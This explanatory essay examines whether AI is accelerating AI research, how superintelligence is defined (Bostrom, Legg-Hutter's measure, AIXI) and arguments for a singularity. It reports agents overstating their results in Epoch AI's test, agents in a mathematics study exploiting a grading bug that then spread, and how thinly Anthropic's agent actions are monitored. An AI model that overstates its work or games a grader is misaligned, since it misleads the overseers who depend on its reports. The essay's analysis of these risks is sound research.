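The agreement between ten and twelve is less impressive than it looks, because the developers in METR's trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower. METR (2026) also points out that people may use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that weren't worth doing before, so they can save a lot of time per task without producing nearly as much extra value.

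The tenfold figure is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's automation ratings. If AI hardly helps with 10% of the work, Amdahl's law allows a tenfold speed-up only if the other 90% takes no time. Perhaps the unassisted tasks take up far less than a tenth of researchers' time, or researchers have moved towards work that AI does well. Or the true figure may be well below ten. For example, if experiments mattered less than Cotra assumes, less extra labour would be enough.

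### What happens when agents work alone

Two tests measured how well agents do without a researcher directing them, and both suggest that people are still doing something important.

Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had six days, web access, $3,000 for model use and computing credits for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

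The agents did all the engineering without help. Their papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, and the researchers rejected both. The agents proposed directions much like the researchers' own, but ruled them out using small datasets they had hand-picked or made up. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model-use budget unspent. AI reviewers criticised the drafts over dozens of rounds, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

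Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But blind review has problems too. Two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a developer can submit many AI-written papers and mention only the one that gets in. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one project in OpenAI's own harness, it failed in almost all the same ways, so the software around the model probably wasn't the main problem.

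Epoch AI's test had a more objective score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how models tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain in score and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

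The models' write-ups overstated what they had achieved, so a laboratory that relied on an agent's own reports could easily overestimate its progress. Two newer models did better but still didn't match the human method. They already knew about that method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention. To test new models fairly, Epoch AI will need methods newer than the models' training data.

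Agents do far better when a program can score each attempt. Kirgis and colleagues list cases where agents beat human experts at making a small language model train faster and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. An agent can try hundreds of changes and keep whatever raises the score. It can't do this when the hard part is deciding what to measure or noticing that the whole approach is wrong.

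These failures are compatible with METR's doubling. If Claude does the engineering and people choose the questions, a company can move much faster even though Claude would produce a poor paper alone. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers described "signs of life". The tests used models older or weaker than the best ones Anthropic had in October, so they may underestimate what Anthropic's best models can do.

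There is good evidence that AI helps researchers and can do much of the engineering in a project, but little evidence that it can choose worthwhile research. METR's assessment makes a closed loop more plausible than it was a year ago, but one rise in the rate of progress doesn't show that each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next.

### A loop that runs through a company

A group of AI systems could form a self-improvement loop even if none of them rewrites itself. Drexler's limited AI services, for example, could improve AI together without any of them being a general agent. Many people instead picture a self-improving AI as a single program that rewrites itself, perhaps against its owners' wishes.

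Managers at Anthropic might decide that the next Claude should be better at biology. Engineers would then ask the current Claude to write training code and analyse experiments. They would review the results, pay for a training run and give the new model to their colleagues, who would use it to work on its successor. If that successor arrives sooner because the new model is better, the process is recursive, even though people set every aim and the model never altered itself.

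Employees can decide what AI agents work on while seeing very little of what the agents do. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents took more than a billion actions in August 2026, and that an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

People can also limit how fast the loop runs. If choosing projects and approving results took 5% of the original research time, and people never got faster at it, Amdahl's law would cap the speed-up at 20 times. A company that wanted to go faster would have to delegate more of those decisions to AI. In Anthropic's scenario for full recursive self-improvement, as The Decoder describes it, only compute limits the pace. The company says it is very unsure whether anyone could keep such AI aligned with human intentions.

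METR's 2026 assessment covers too short a period to show whether a loop like this is already running. Later assessments could track how long equally large improvements take over several generations, and whether growth in compute, staff or spending explains any change. Companies could also randomly assign comparable projects to teams using either the newest model or the previous one. If the newest model's lead over its predecessor kept growing from one generation to the next, that would be strong evidence of a loop. A steady pace of improvement would be harder to interpret, because if ideas are getting harder to find, AI may have to help more every year just to keep progress from slowing.

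## Deciding whether a system is superintelligent

Many people expect a self-improvement loop, if one starts, to lead to superintelligence. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as early as next year. This prediction is hard to check because some definitions require a system to outperform the best individual and others a whole field of research.

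### Whom a superintelligence has to beat

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, but today's definitions draw more on Nick Bostrom's work. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" across nearly all fields, which for Bostrom include social skills, wisdom and creative work in science. Under this definition, a superintelligence could run on one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious.

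Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence. They can do things that no individual can, but they aren't intellects, and at many tasks they do much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described three forms that a superintelligence could take:

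- A **speed superintelligence** does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At 1,000 times human speed, it would get through ten years of thinking in under four days. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, notes that the outside world would seem very slow to it.
- A **collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller intellects. Together they far outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Adding members or organising them better improves it, and it does best on work that divides into parts.
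- A **quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind but much cleverer, so it can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice.

The collective form doesn't quite reverse Bostrom's earlier view of companies, because a collective superintelligence has to far outperform every existing organisation.

A system could have one form without the others. A very fast copy of an average office worker could process a year's expense claims in a morning, but might never find a proof that requires a great mathematician, however long it tried. Genewein and colleagues similarly note that using more computing power to run more copies of an AI doesn't make any one copy more intelligent, though a large organisation of copies might achieve much more than one could.

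Morris and colleagues call a general system artificial superintelligence (ASI) if it reaches their top level, which requires beating every individual on most cognitive tasks. They expect "most" to mean a very high share, though probably not 100%, and they set no minimum margin. They add that such a system might have skills that no person has, such as communicating with animals.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, has more than 71,000 signatures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports doing so and scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and controllably. The demand doesn't define superintelligence, but a paragraph of context describes the AI companies' goal as superintelligence that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

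The Statement's definition requires a system to outperform humans by a clear margin, and on a broader range of tasks than Morris and colleagues' "most". But "all humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together. A legislature that turned the Statement into law would have to choose one of these readings and find a way to judge a system before anyone had finished building it.

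### Twenty thousand experts with the technology of 2010

Genewein and colleagues specify the comparison group more clearly, defining artificial superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks people care about. As a rough minimum, it must reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it must take a year or less. If the group has 20,000 members, the system has to outdo 200,000 person-years of work within that year.

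The experts may use only the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010. The date is somewhat arbitrary, but a cutoff is needed because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without one, people could in theory match any superintelligence by building another and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues think their imaginary group would have too little time and too few people to build one.

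The tenfold speed requirement is harder to apply. Genewein and colleagues list the time that real-world experiments take as a limit on any superintelligence, because nobody can simulate every experiment on living things or societies accurately enough to skip it. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, no system can finish it in six months. The requirement seems reasonable for designing the trial and analysing its results, but not for following the patients. For the same reason, a system could be superintelligent and still be unable to cure ageing.

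They also considered and rejected a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is superintelligent if it does virtually as well alone as with a large group of people helping. A hospital might ask an AI to design a treatment, then to design another with 1,000 doctors contributing. If the doctors made no difference, and the same was true of nearly every other task, people would be obsolete in this sense.

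Genewein and colleagues rejected it for two reasons. It could set a much higher bar than their own definition, because people who use AI may keep adding something long after the AI alone can beat any group working with 2010 technology. The name also encourages readers to think that people would be obsolete, which is far from true. Even if people could contribute no useful thinking, somebody would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile.

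| Definition | Whom the system must beat | On what | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (1998) | The best human minds | Practically every field | It must be "much smarter" |
| Morris and colleagues, level 5 | Every individual | Most cognitive tasks | Any margin |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | "All humans" | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all tasks of human interest | Better results in a tenth of the time |
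| Human obsolescence (rejected) | The same system with people helping | General intelligence overall | The help adds virtually nothing |

### A score over every computable task

Genewein and colleagues don't give an exact threshold for superintelligence. They use their definition informally and ground it in the measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both of whom are among the paper's authors. For an agent π, the measure is

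Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ^π

The symbols mean the following:

- **μ** is an environment, which is a world for the agent to act in together with a rule for rewarding it. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could simulate.
- **V_μ^π** is the total reward that agent π can expect to earn in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of μ. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates μ on a chosen reference computer.
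- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight that μ gets. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

Suppose there are only three environments, with unrealistically short programs. In the first, a button always gives a reward. In the second, the reward alternates between two buttons. The third is a maze with a reward at the exit. One agent is good at mazes and the other at buttons.

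| Environment | K | Weight | Maze expert's reward | Button expert's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button | 2 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Alternating buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Maze | 6 | 1/64 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| **Ordinary average** | | | **0.63** | **0.63** |
| **Υ** | | | **0.19** | **0.33** |

For the maze expert, the sum is 0.5/4 + 0.4/8 + 1/64, or about 0.19. The agents have the same ordinary average, but the button expert has a much higher Υ because it does best in the simpler environments. The maze expert's perfect run through the maze adds less than 0.016 to its sum, which is less than it would gain by raising its reward in the one-button game from 0.5 to 0.57.

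### AIXI and the argument for a continuum

Hutter's agent AIXI gets the highest possible Υ. It begins with every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives simpler hypotheses more weight.

Suppose only two hypotheses matter. The first, that the left button always gives a reward, takes two bits to describe. The second, that the buttons take turns giving a reward, starting with the left one, takes three bits. AIXI initially assigns the simpler hypothesis twice the probability of the other. It presses the left button and gets a reward, which fits both hypotheses, so the odds stay the same. If it presses the left button again and gets nothing, it rules out the simpler hypothesis.

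At each step, AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward under the hypotheses that remain. This rule also determines how much it explores. It will try an unfamiliar button if it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up by trying, and it stops experimenting once it is sure enough.

No other agent has a higher weighted total than AIXI, though a program written for mazes could easily beat it in a maze. AIXI is a method of learning, not a finished product, so Genewein and colleagues say it should be compared with the method used to train a language model. AIXI would have to see the same training data before it could be compared with a trained model.

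Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can carry out the calculations it requires. But researchers can write programs that approximate it and are guaranteed to get closer as they use more computing power. Genewein and colleagues therefore argue that intelligence is a continuum with AIXI at the far end, and that nothing special happens at the human level. They see little need to decide exactly which values of Υ count as AGI and ASI, as long as the two values are far apart.

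This is a good argument that greater-than-human intelligence is possible. It is much weaker evidence of how far or how fast a real system could improve, since the brute-force approximations need rapidly increasing computing power for steady gains. Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge that a real system's skills may improve unevenly, so it could have a very high Υ and still be worse than people at some ordinary jobs.

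### Problems with the measure

Nobody can calculate Υ, for the same reason that nobody can build AIXI. No program can find K for every environment, and there are infinitely many environments to test, so we can't work out the Υ of GPT-6.2 Astra or of a person. Genewein and colleagues accept this and say they don't use the score literally.

The weights also depend on the reference computer. Suppose a different computer has a built-in command for simulating mazes, so the maze takes only two bits, while the one-button game takes five and the alternating buttons take six. The maze expert now scores 0.27 and the button expert 0.09, although neither agent has changed.

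The measure's dependence on the choice of reference computer is a quite serious problem for anyone who wants to rank real systems. Changing computers adds at most a fixed number of bits to K, because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length. But even a translation program of 100 bits could change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that, with a suitably chosen reference computer, practically any computable agent can have a nearly perfect score.

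Perhaps the most practical problem is that almost none of the tasks in the sum matter to anyone. A program that simulated a hospital ward in useful detail might be millions of bits long, which would give the ward so little weight that an agent could let every patient die without noticeably lowering its Υ. Conversely, a system that excelled at everything people do could have a mediocre Υ if it did badly in simple environments that nobody cares about.

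Genewein and colleagues suggest limiting the sum to tasks of current and future human interest, or giving such tasks more weight. A strict limit would invalidate many of the guarantees about AIXI. It would also require someone to choose the tasks, the same problem Morris and colleagues had with their matrix. The measure is useful for thinking about what "more intelligent than people" could mean in general, but it can't settle whether a particular system qualifies.

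### Superintelligence without goals of its own

The definitions from Bostrom, the Statement, Morris and colleagues, and Genewein and colleagues all describe how well a system performs, and none requires it to set its own goals. A system that did every job better than 20,000 experts would qualify as superintelligent even if a research institute had chosen each job.

AIXI, the most intelligent agent possible by this measure, does not set its own final goals. The reward is part of the environment, and AIXI pursues whatever earns it, whether that is curing patients or pressing a button.

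A superintelligent system might have goals of its own, and many people's worries about superintelligence depend on whether it would. But calling a system superintelligent is not evidence that it has such goals. A system that only does what people tell it to could still be superintelligent.

### Superhuman in one field

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists, but Morris and colleagues rate it Superhuman only as a narrow system. Genewein and colleagues also rule out AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo as superintelligences because they are narrow. Few people would mistake AlphaFold for a superintelligence, since it obviously can't write a letter or plan a holiday.

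The mathematical results of 2026 are easier to misread. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own count, the AI fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which the paper very roughly estimates at $100 to $1,000. Most results are general proofs, and only 21% are counterexamples.

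One of the papers contains a large step towards proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero. Whether the hypothesis is true determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians had shown that any exceptions to it must lie in a particular strip, but had ruled out only a sliver of that strip. The AI's 199-page proof ruled out a quarter of it.

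About six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, settled the whole hypothesis, according to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). A few years earlier, people had mocked such models because they couldn't multiply numbers reliably. In mid-2025, AI made headlines by matching the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By early December 2026, AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

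djbinder calls the best AI systems "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems", and this seems right. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, and it is hard to think of any individual who solved open problems in so many areas of mathematics so quickly.

A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may not be able to manage an office. People may reasonably assume that it can, because general-purpose models also write software and hold conversations, but mathematics suits these systems unusually well. A problem often has an exact statement, a computer can check many of the proofs, and a failed attempt does little harm. Managing an office has none of these advantages. GPT-6 Astra, which is nearly perfect on a set of very hard mathematics problems, failed more than half of the tasks in a test of automating office work.

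Finding proofs is only part of mathematics. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is understanding, not theorems by themselves. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, but had no doubt that some would follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas. He adds that people could leave the understanding to AI if they were happy to.

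### Verdicts on the best current systems

No current system is superintelligent under any of these definitions. But the definitions classify proof-finding alone differently, which helps show what each one measures.

| Definition | Across cognitive tasks | For finding proofs alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (1998) | No | Yes |
| Morris and colleagues, level 5 | No | Yes, as a narrow system |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | No | Yes, if "all humans" means individuals |
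| Genewein and colleagues | No | On some problems, but perhaps not reliably |
| Human obsolescence | No | No |

The middle column is the one that matters for superintelligence, and the evidence there mostly counts against it. Epoch AI tested models on its own work, and even the two strongest fell short of its standard for an employee. A system that can't match a competent employee at such work hasn't outperformed every human at it, let alone 20,000 experts.

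Morris and colleagues' level is probably the closest to being met, because a system has to beat everyone on only "most" tasks, and by any margin. If an evaluator's list were mainly mathematics, programming and exam questions, a current system might beat everyone on more than half of it. That wouldn't be enough if "most" means a very high share, as Morris and colleagues expect. But without an agreed list, someone could make a superficially plausible case that the level has already been reached.

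Genewein and colleagues' threshold is hard to apply to mathematics. The mathematicians who tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis weren't a coordinated group, and 20,000 of them might have succeeded if they had concentrated on it for ten years. The AI is also far from reliably solving whatever it is given. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, so the 372 with results are about 9%. Nobody knows how many of the others a huge group of experts could have solved.

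AI has not made human researchers obsolete, even for finding proofs. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) observes that they still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. A proper test would give the same problems to an AI working alone and to the same AI working with mathematicians. If the mathematicians made no difference to how many problems were solved, the AI would pass the test for finding proofs, but somebody would still have to decide which problems were worth solving.

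Bostrom's three forms lead to a slightly different assessment. Current systems are very fast, and Genewein and colleagues note that they can take in several books within seconds. But a speed superintelligence has to be able to do everything a typical human mind can do, and current systems still can't. Large teams of agents have some of the advantages of the collective form, but there is no good evidence that any team far outperforms existing organisations across many domains.

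It is less clear whether the mathematics shows superhuman quality. Leech and colleagues say that the October paper on the Riemann hypothesis describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. People might have managed that with enough time, in which case the AI's advantage was closer to speed than to quality. But Aaronson says the 372 results contain clever new ideas. Mathematicians could learn more by looking in the proofs for steps that they can check but can't imagine a person having thought of.

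As systems improve, the same model could easily count as superintelligent under one definition and not under another. Suppose a model released next year is slightly better than the best person at 95% of cognitive tasks. It would probably be superintelligent under Morris and colleagues' definition. It wouldn't be under Bostrom's, because it isn't much smarter than the best human minds. It might also be far from outperforming 20,000 experts. A forecaster who had predicted superintelligence for that year could be right or wrong, depending on which definition they had in mind.

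## Judging claims about a singularity

No test of a single system could establish a singularity, so the evidence has to come from how technology develops over time. "Singularity" has at least four meanings, and evidence for one can count against another.

### Four claims behind one word

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) predicted an **intelligence explosion**. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed everyone at such activities could design a better machine, which could then design one better still. Good thought people would probably build the first such machine before 2000.

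The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted a **horizon** past which forecasting fails. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he called it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". People can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can, and he expected minds greater than ours to bring an equally large change. Such minds might come from AI, computer networks, brain-computer interfaces or biology. He said he would be surprised if they appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

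The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted **steady exponential change** that transforms life. According to a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, he extended trends such as Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and the falling cost of gene sequencing, and dated the singularity to 2045. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) quotes his expectations, which include an end to ageing, pollution, hunger and poverty.

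The strictest claim is that speed or intelligence will become infinite in a finite time. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with a 1985 argument of this kind.

In a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people mix up different ideas of the singularity. He distinguished three schools, associated with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good, and argued that their modest claims support each other but their strong claims conflict. In its strong form, Kurzweil's school holds that smooth curves let us predict quite precisely when new technologies will arrive. Vinge's holds that nobody can predict anything that happens after smarter-than-human minds appear. Good's holds that each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction. Someone who extends Moore's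 law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human minds, therefore contradicts both Vinge and Good.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Infinite growth in finite time | A growth rate that keeps rising as the quantity grows, with no sign of levelling off |
| Intelligence explosion | Generations of AI that each produce a much better successor, far past the human level |
| Horizon | Forecasts that become much worse once smarter-than-human minds exist |
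| Steady exponential change | Long-run trends that keep the same doubling time |

Vinge's claim about unpredictability is the hardest to assess, and its strong form seems overstated. Yudkowsky illustrates the claim with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves nobody could predict without playing at its level. But even a beginner could have predicted that Deep Blue would beat them. Greater intelligence can make the result easier to predict even when it makes a system's methods harder to foresee.

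### Why exponential growth isn't enough

Suppose *x* is some measure of AI's capability, which starts at 1, and *t* is the time in years. Two simple rules for its growth are

exponential: d*x*/d*t* = 0.1*x*, so *x* = e^(0.1*t*)

hyperbolic: d*x*/d*t* = 0.1*x*², so *x* = 1/(1 − 0.1*t*)

| Years | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 |
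| 10 | 2.7 | No finite value |

Both curves start out growing at 10% a year. The exponential curve keeps that rate, so it doubles every 6.9 years. It eventually passes any given number, but it's finite on every date.

On the hyperbolic curve, the growth rate is proportional to *x*, so it reaches 100% a year when *x* is 10. The first doubling takes five years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into the ten years, which makes this the only curve with a singularity in the strict sense.

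Chalmers quotes a version of this argument that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. If computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and AI systems do the work, their first doubling takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, for a total of four years. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and points out that it could happen without an intelligence explosion, because a faster mind isn't necessarily more intelligent.

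Real growth can't follow such a curve to the end. For example, *x* might be the number of jobs a computer does in an hour. A job takes 60 minutes at the start, 30 after five years and six after nine. The time per job falls by six minutes a year, so it would reach zero after ten years. No computer can do a job in no time, so the trend has to stop before then.

Limits can be almost invisible beforehand. If *x* can never exceed 100, a simple way to change the rule is

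d*x*/d*t* = 0.1*x*²(1 − *x*/100)

When *x* is 10, growth is only 10% slower than on the unlimited curve, and someone with noisy data would probably miss the difference. Growth then slows until *x* levels off near 100, which gives an S-shaped curve.

World population, for example, grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. Thorstad describes a famous 1960 model by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues in which population becomes infinite in 2026. The United Nations now expects world population to level off, and in 2019 it projected a population of about 11 billion in 2100.

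So the strict claim is almost certainly false of anything physical. But the other three could still be true, because growth can go far past the human level before it slows. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human brains are close to the physical limits on intelligence.

### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers uses "singularity" in Good's sense and turns Good's paragraph into an argument with three premises. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for artificial intelligence more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

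| Premise | What it claims | Properties it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | There will be AI within centuries | Performance and generality |
| Extension | If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades | Performance and generality, at a higher level |
| Amplification | If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades | Recursive self-improvement, and the task execution needed to finish each design |

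Each premise holds only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. Chalmers mentions disasters, but he thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation. People might ban the research, or an AI+ might not want to create a successor. None of the premises requires a system to set its own goals, though, because people could ask each system to design the next.

He supports equivalence with two arguments. First, the brain seems to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

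The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an "extendible method", meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction isn't extendible, since parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Machine learning probably is, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading models come from machine learning, so the premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

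Amplification is the controversial step. It rests on a "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting system. But Chalmers acknowledges that returns might diminish. If the gains start at 10% and halve with each generation, even an infinite number of generations adds only about 21% in total.

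These percentages assume that intelligence has a natural unit. Chalmers points out that if the argument works on one scale, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. He also shows that the argument can avoid the word "intelligence", because it needs only some ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about.

The link between an AI system's ability to design better AI systems and its other capacities may be weak. Chalmers finds the link more plausible for doing science than for being happy, and current models' uneven abilities are a reason to be cautious about assuming it.

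### Whether the growth would last

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may reach roughly human intelligence, but he objects to the claim that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through many cycles of self-improvement. He thinks this claim is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence, and that Chalmers and Bostrom don't provide it.

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability separated inventing the computer from inventing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also doesn't show that intelligence and design ability go together, because many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much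 worse at designing computers.

Bostrom's model, from his 2014 book, is

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort, and recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. Suppose optimisation power is proportional to the AI's intelligence *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, the growth rate is proportional to *I*², which gives the hyperbolic curve. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, intelligence grows only linearly.

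Bostrom derived falling recalcitrance from the assumption that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that the effort wasn't constant, since the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. This pattern is common because researchers tend to use up the easy ideas first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced over 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s.

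An intelligence explosion can still happen despite diminishing returns if AI's research output grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Suppose each doubling of AI's capability takes 1.5 times as much research as the previous one, but also doubles the amount of research that AI does in a month. If the first doubling takes eight months, the next takes six and the third takes four and a half. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research as the previous one, progress slows, and the doublings take eight months, then 12, then 18.

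The figures for Moore's law are less discouraging than they sound. Research effort rose 18-fold over 43 years while the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, so each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. If AI had been doing the research and its output had also doubled each time, the doublings would have come faster. This assumes that only research effort limited progress in chips, which is unrealistic.

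Thorstad's point about bottlenecks therefore seems stronger. A single slow step, such as building a chip factory, can hold up the whole process, just as unautomated work limits a laboratory's speed. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip designs or chip production. Software has the shortest delays and will probably be automated first, while chip production has the longest because it requires new factories. A software explosion might run short of chips and then continue more slowly as the other loops caught up.

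Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in 50 years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains.

Whether growth looks linear also depends on the scale. Chess ratings are roughly logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad invited defenders of the singularity hypothesis to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizons are now a reasonable candidate, at least for software tasks.

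His objections are most convincing against growth that continues until AI is as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, and weaker against shorter explosions. *Rebooting the singularity* defends the hypothesis but describes it only as rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. Chalmers likewise says that proportionality needs to hold only until AI reaches superintelligence.

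### Frictions and a tenfold growth rate

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could slow AI down on the way to superintelligence, along with what might counter each one.

| Possible friction | What might counter it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Simulations, and data that AI systems generate |
| Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI, and more efficient methods |
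| Large pretrained neural networks aren't enough | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Research gets harder | Many more AI researchers, and better ones |
| AI trained on human ideas can't form new concepts | Learning from direct contact with the world, or large groups of AIs |
| Nobody can score general ability above the human level | AI that helps to write and mark tests |
| People slow AI down after accidents or a public backlash | Economic and military competition |

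They expect that research may slow only a little as it gets harder. It took decades to train enough people to keep Moore's law going, but a company could run about 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within hours by taking computing power from other work. The copies would still have to wait for experiments.

To illustrate the problem with new concepts, they imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think such a model would be very unlikely to work out general relativity.

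The scoring problem has already appeared on a small scale. In one study, a group of agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents reported the cheating and organised a boycott, but they had no power to stop it. In a self-improvement loop, a flaw like this could make each generation better at cheating without improving its mathematics.

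Genewein and colleagues also estimate how fast **effective compute** is growing. This is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, since an algorithm that needs a third of the computing is as useful as three times the hardware. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

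They round this down to tenfold growth a year. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. For each copy of today's AI running now, that would be enough to run more than one copy for every person on Earth.

This is very fast, but growth at a constant tenfold rate is exponential, so it supports Kurzweil's claim and not the strict one. It also can't last indefinitely. If spending started at $100 billion a year and grew 2.5-fold annually, it would pass $950 trillion after ten years, several times the output of the world economy. If spending didn't grow, Genewein and colleagues would still expect the cost of a fixed AI job to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

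More computing power doesn't bring a proportional increase in capability. If each equal step in capability requires ten times as much effective compute, tenfold annual growth in effective compute produces one step a year. Genewein and colleagues think AI research done by AI could make growth faster than exponential, at least for a while, but they don't know when frictions would slow it down.

### Forecasts and what they forecast

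The best-known recent forecasts are about powerful AI, and they use different definitions. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, reported most of them in November 2026.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ege Erdil | An intelligence explosion that produces AIs more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | The same | More than 50% before 2029 |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | One in three within a year |
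| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 |

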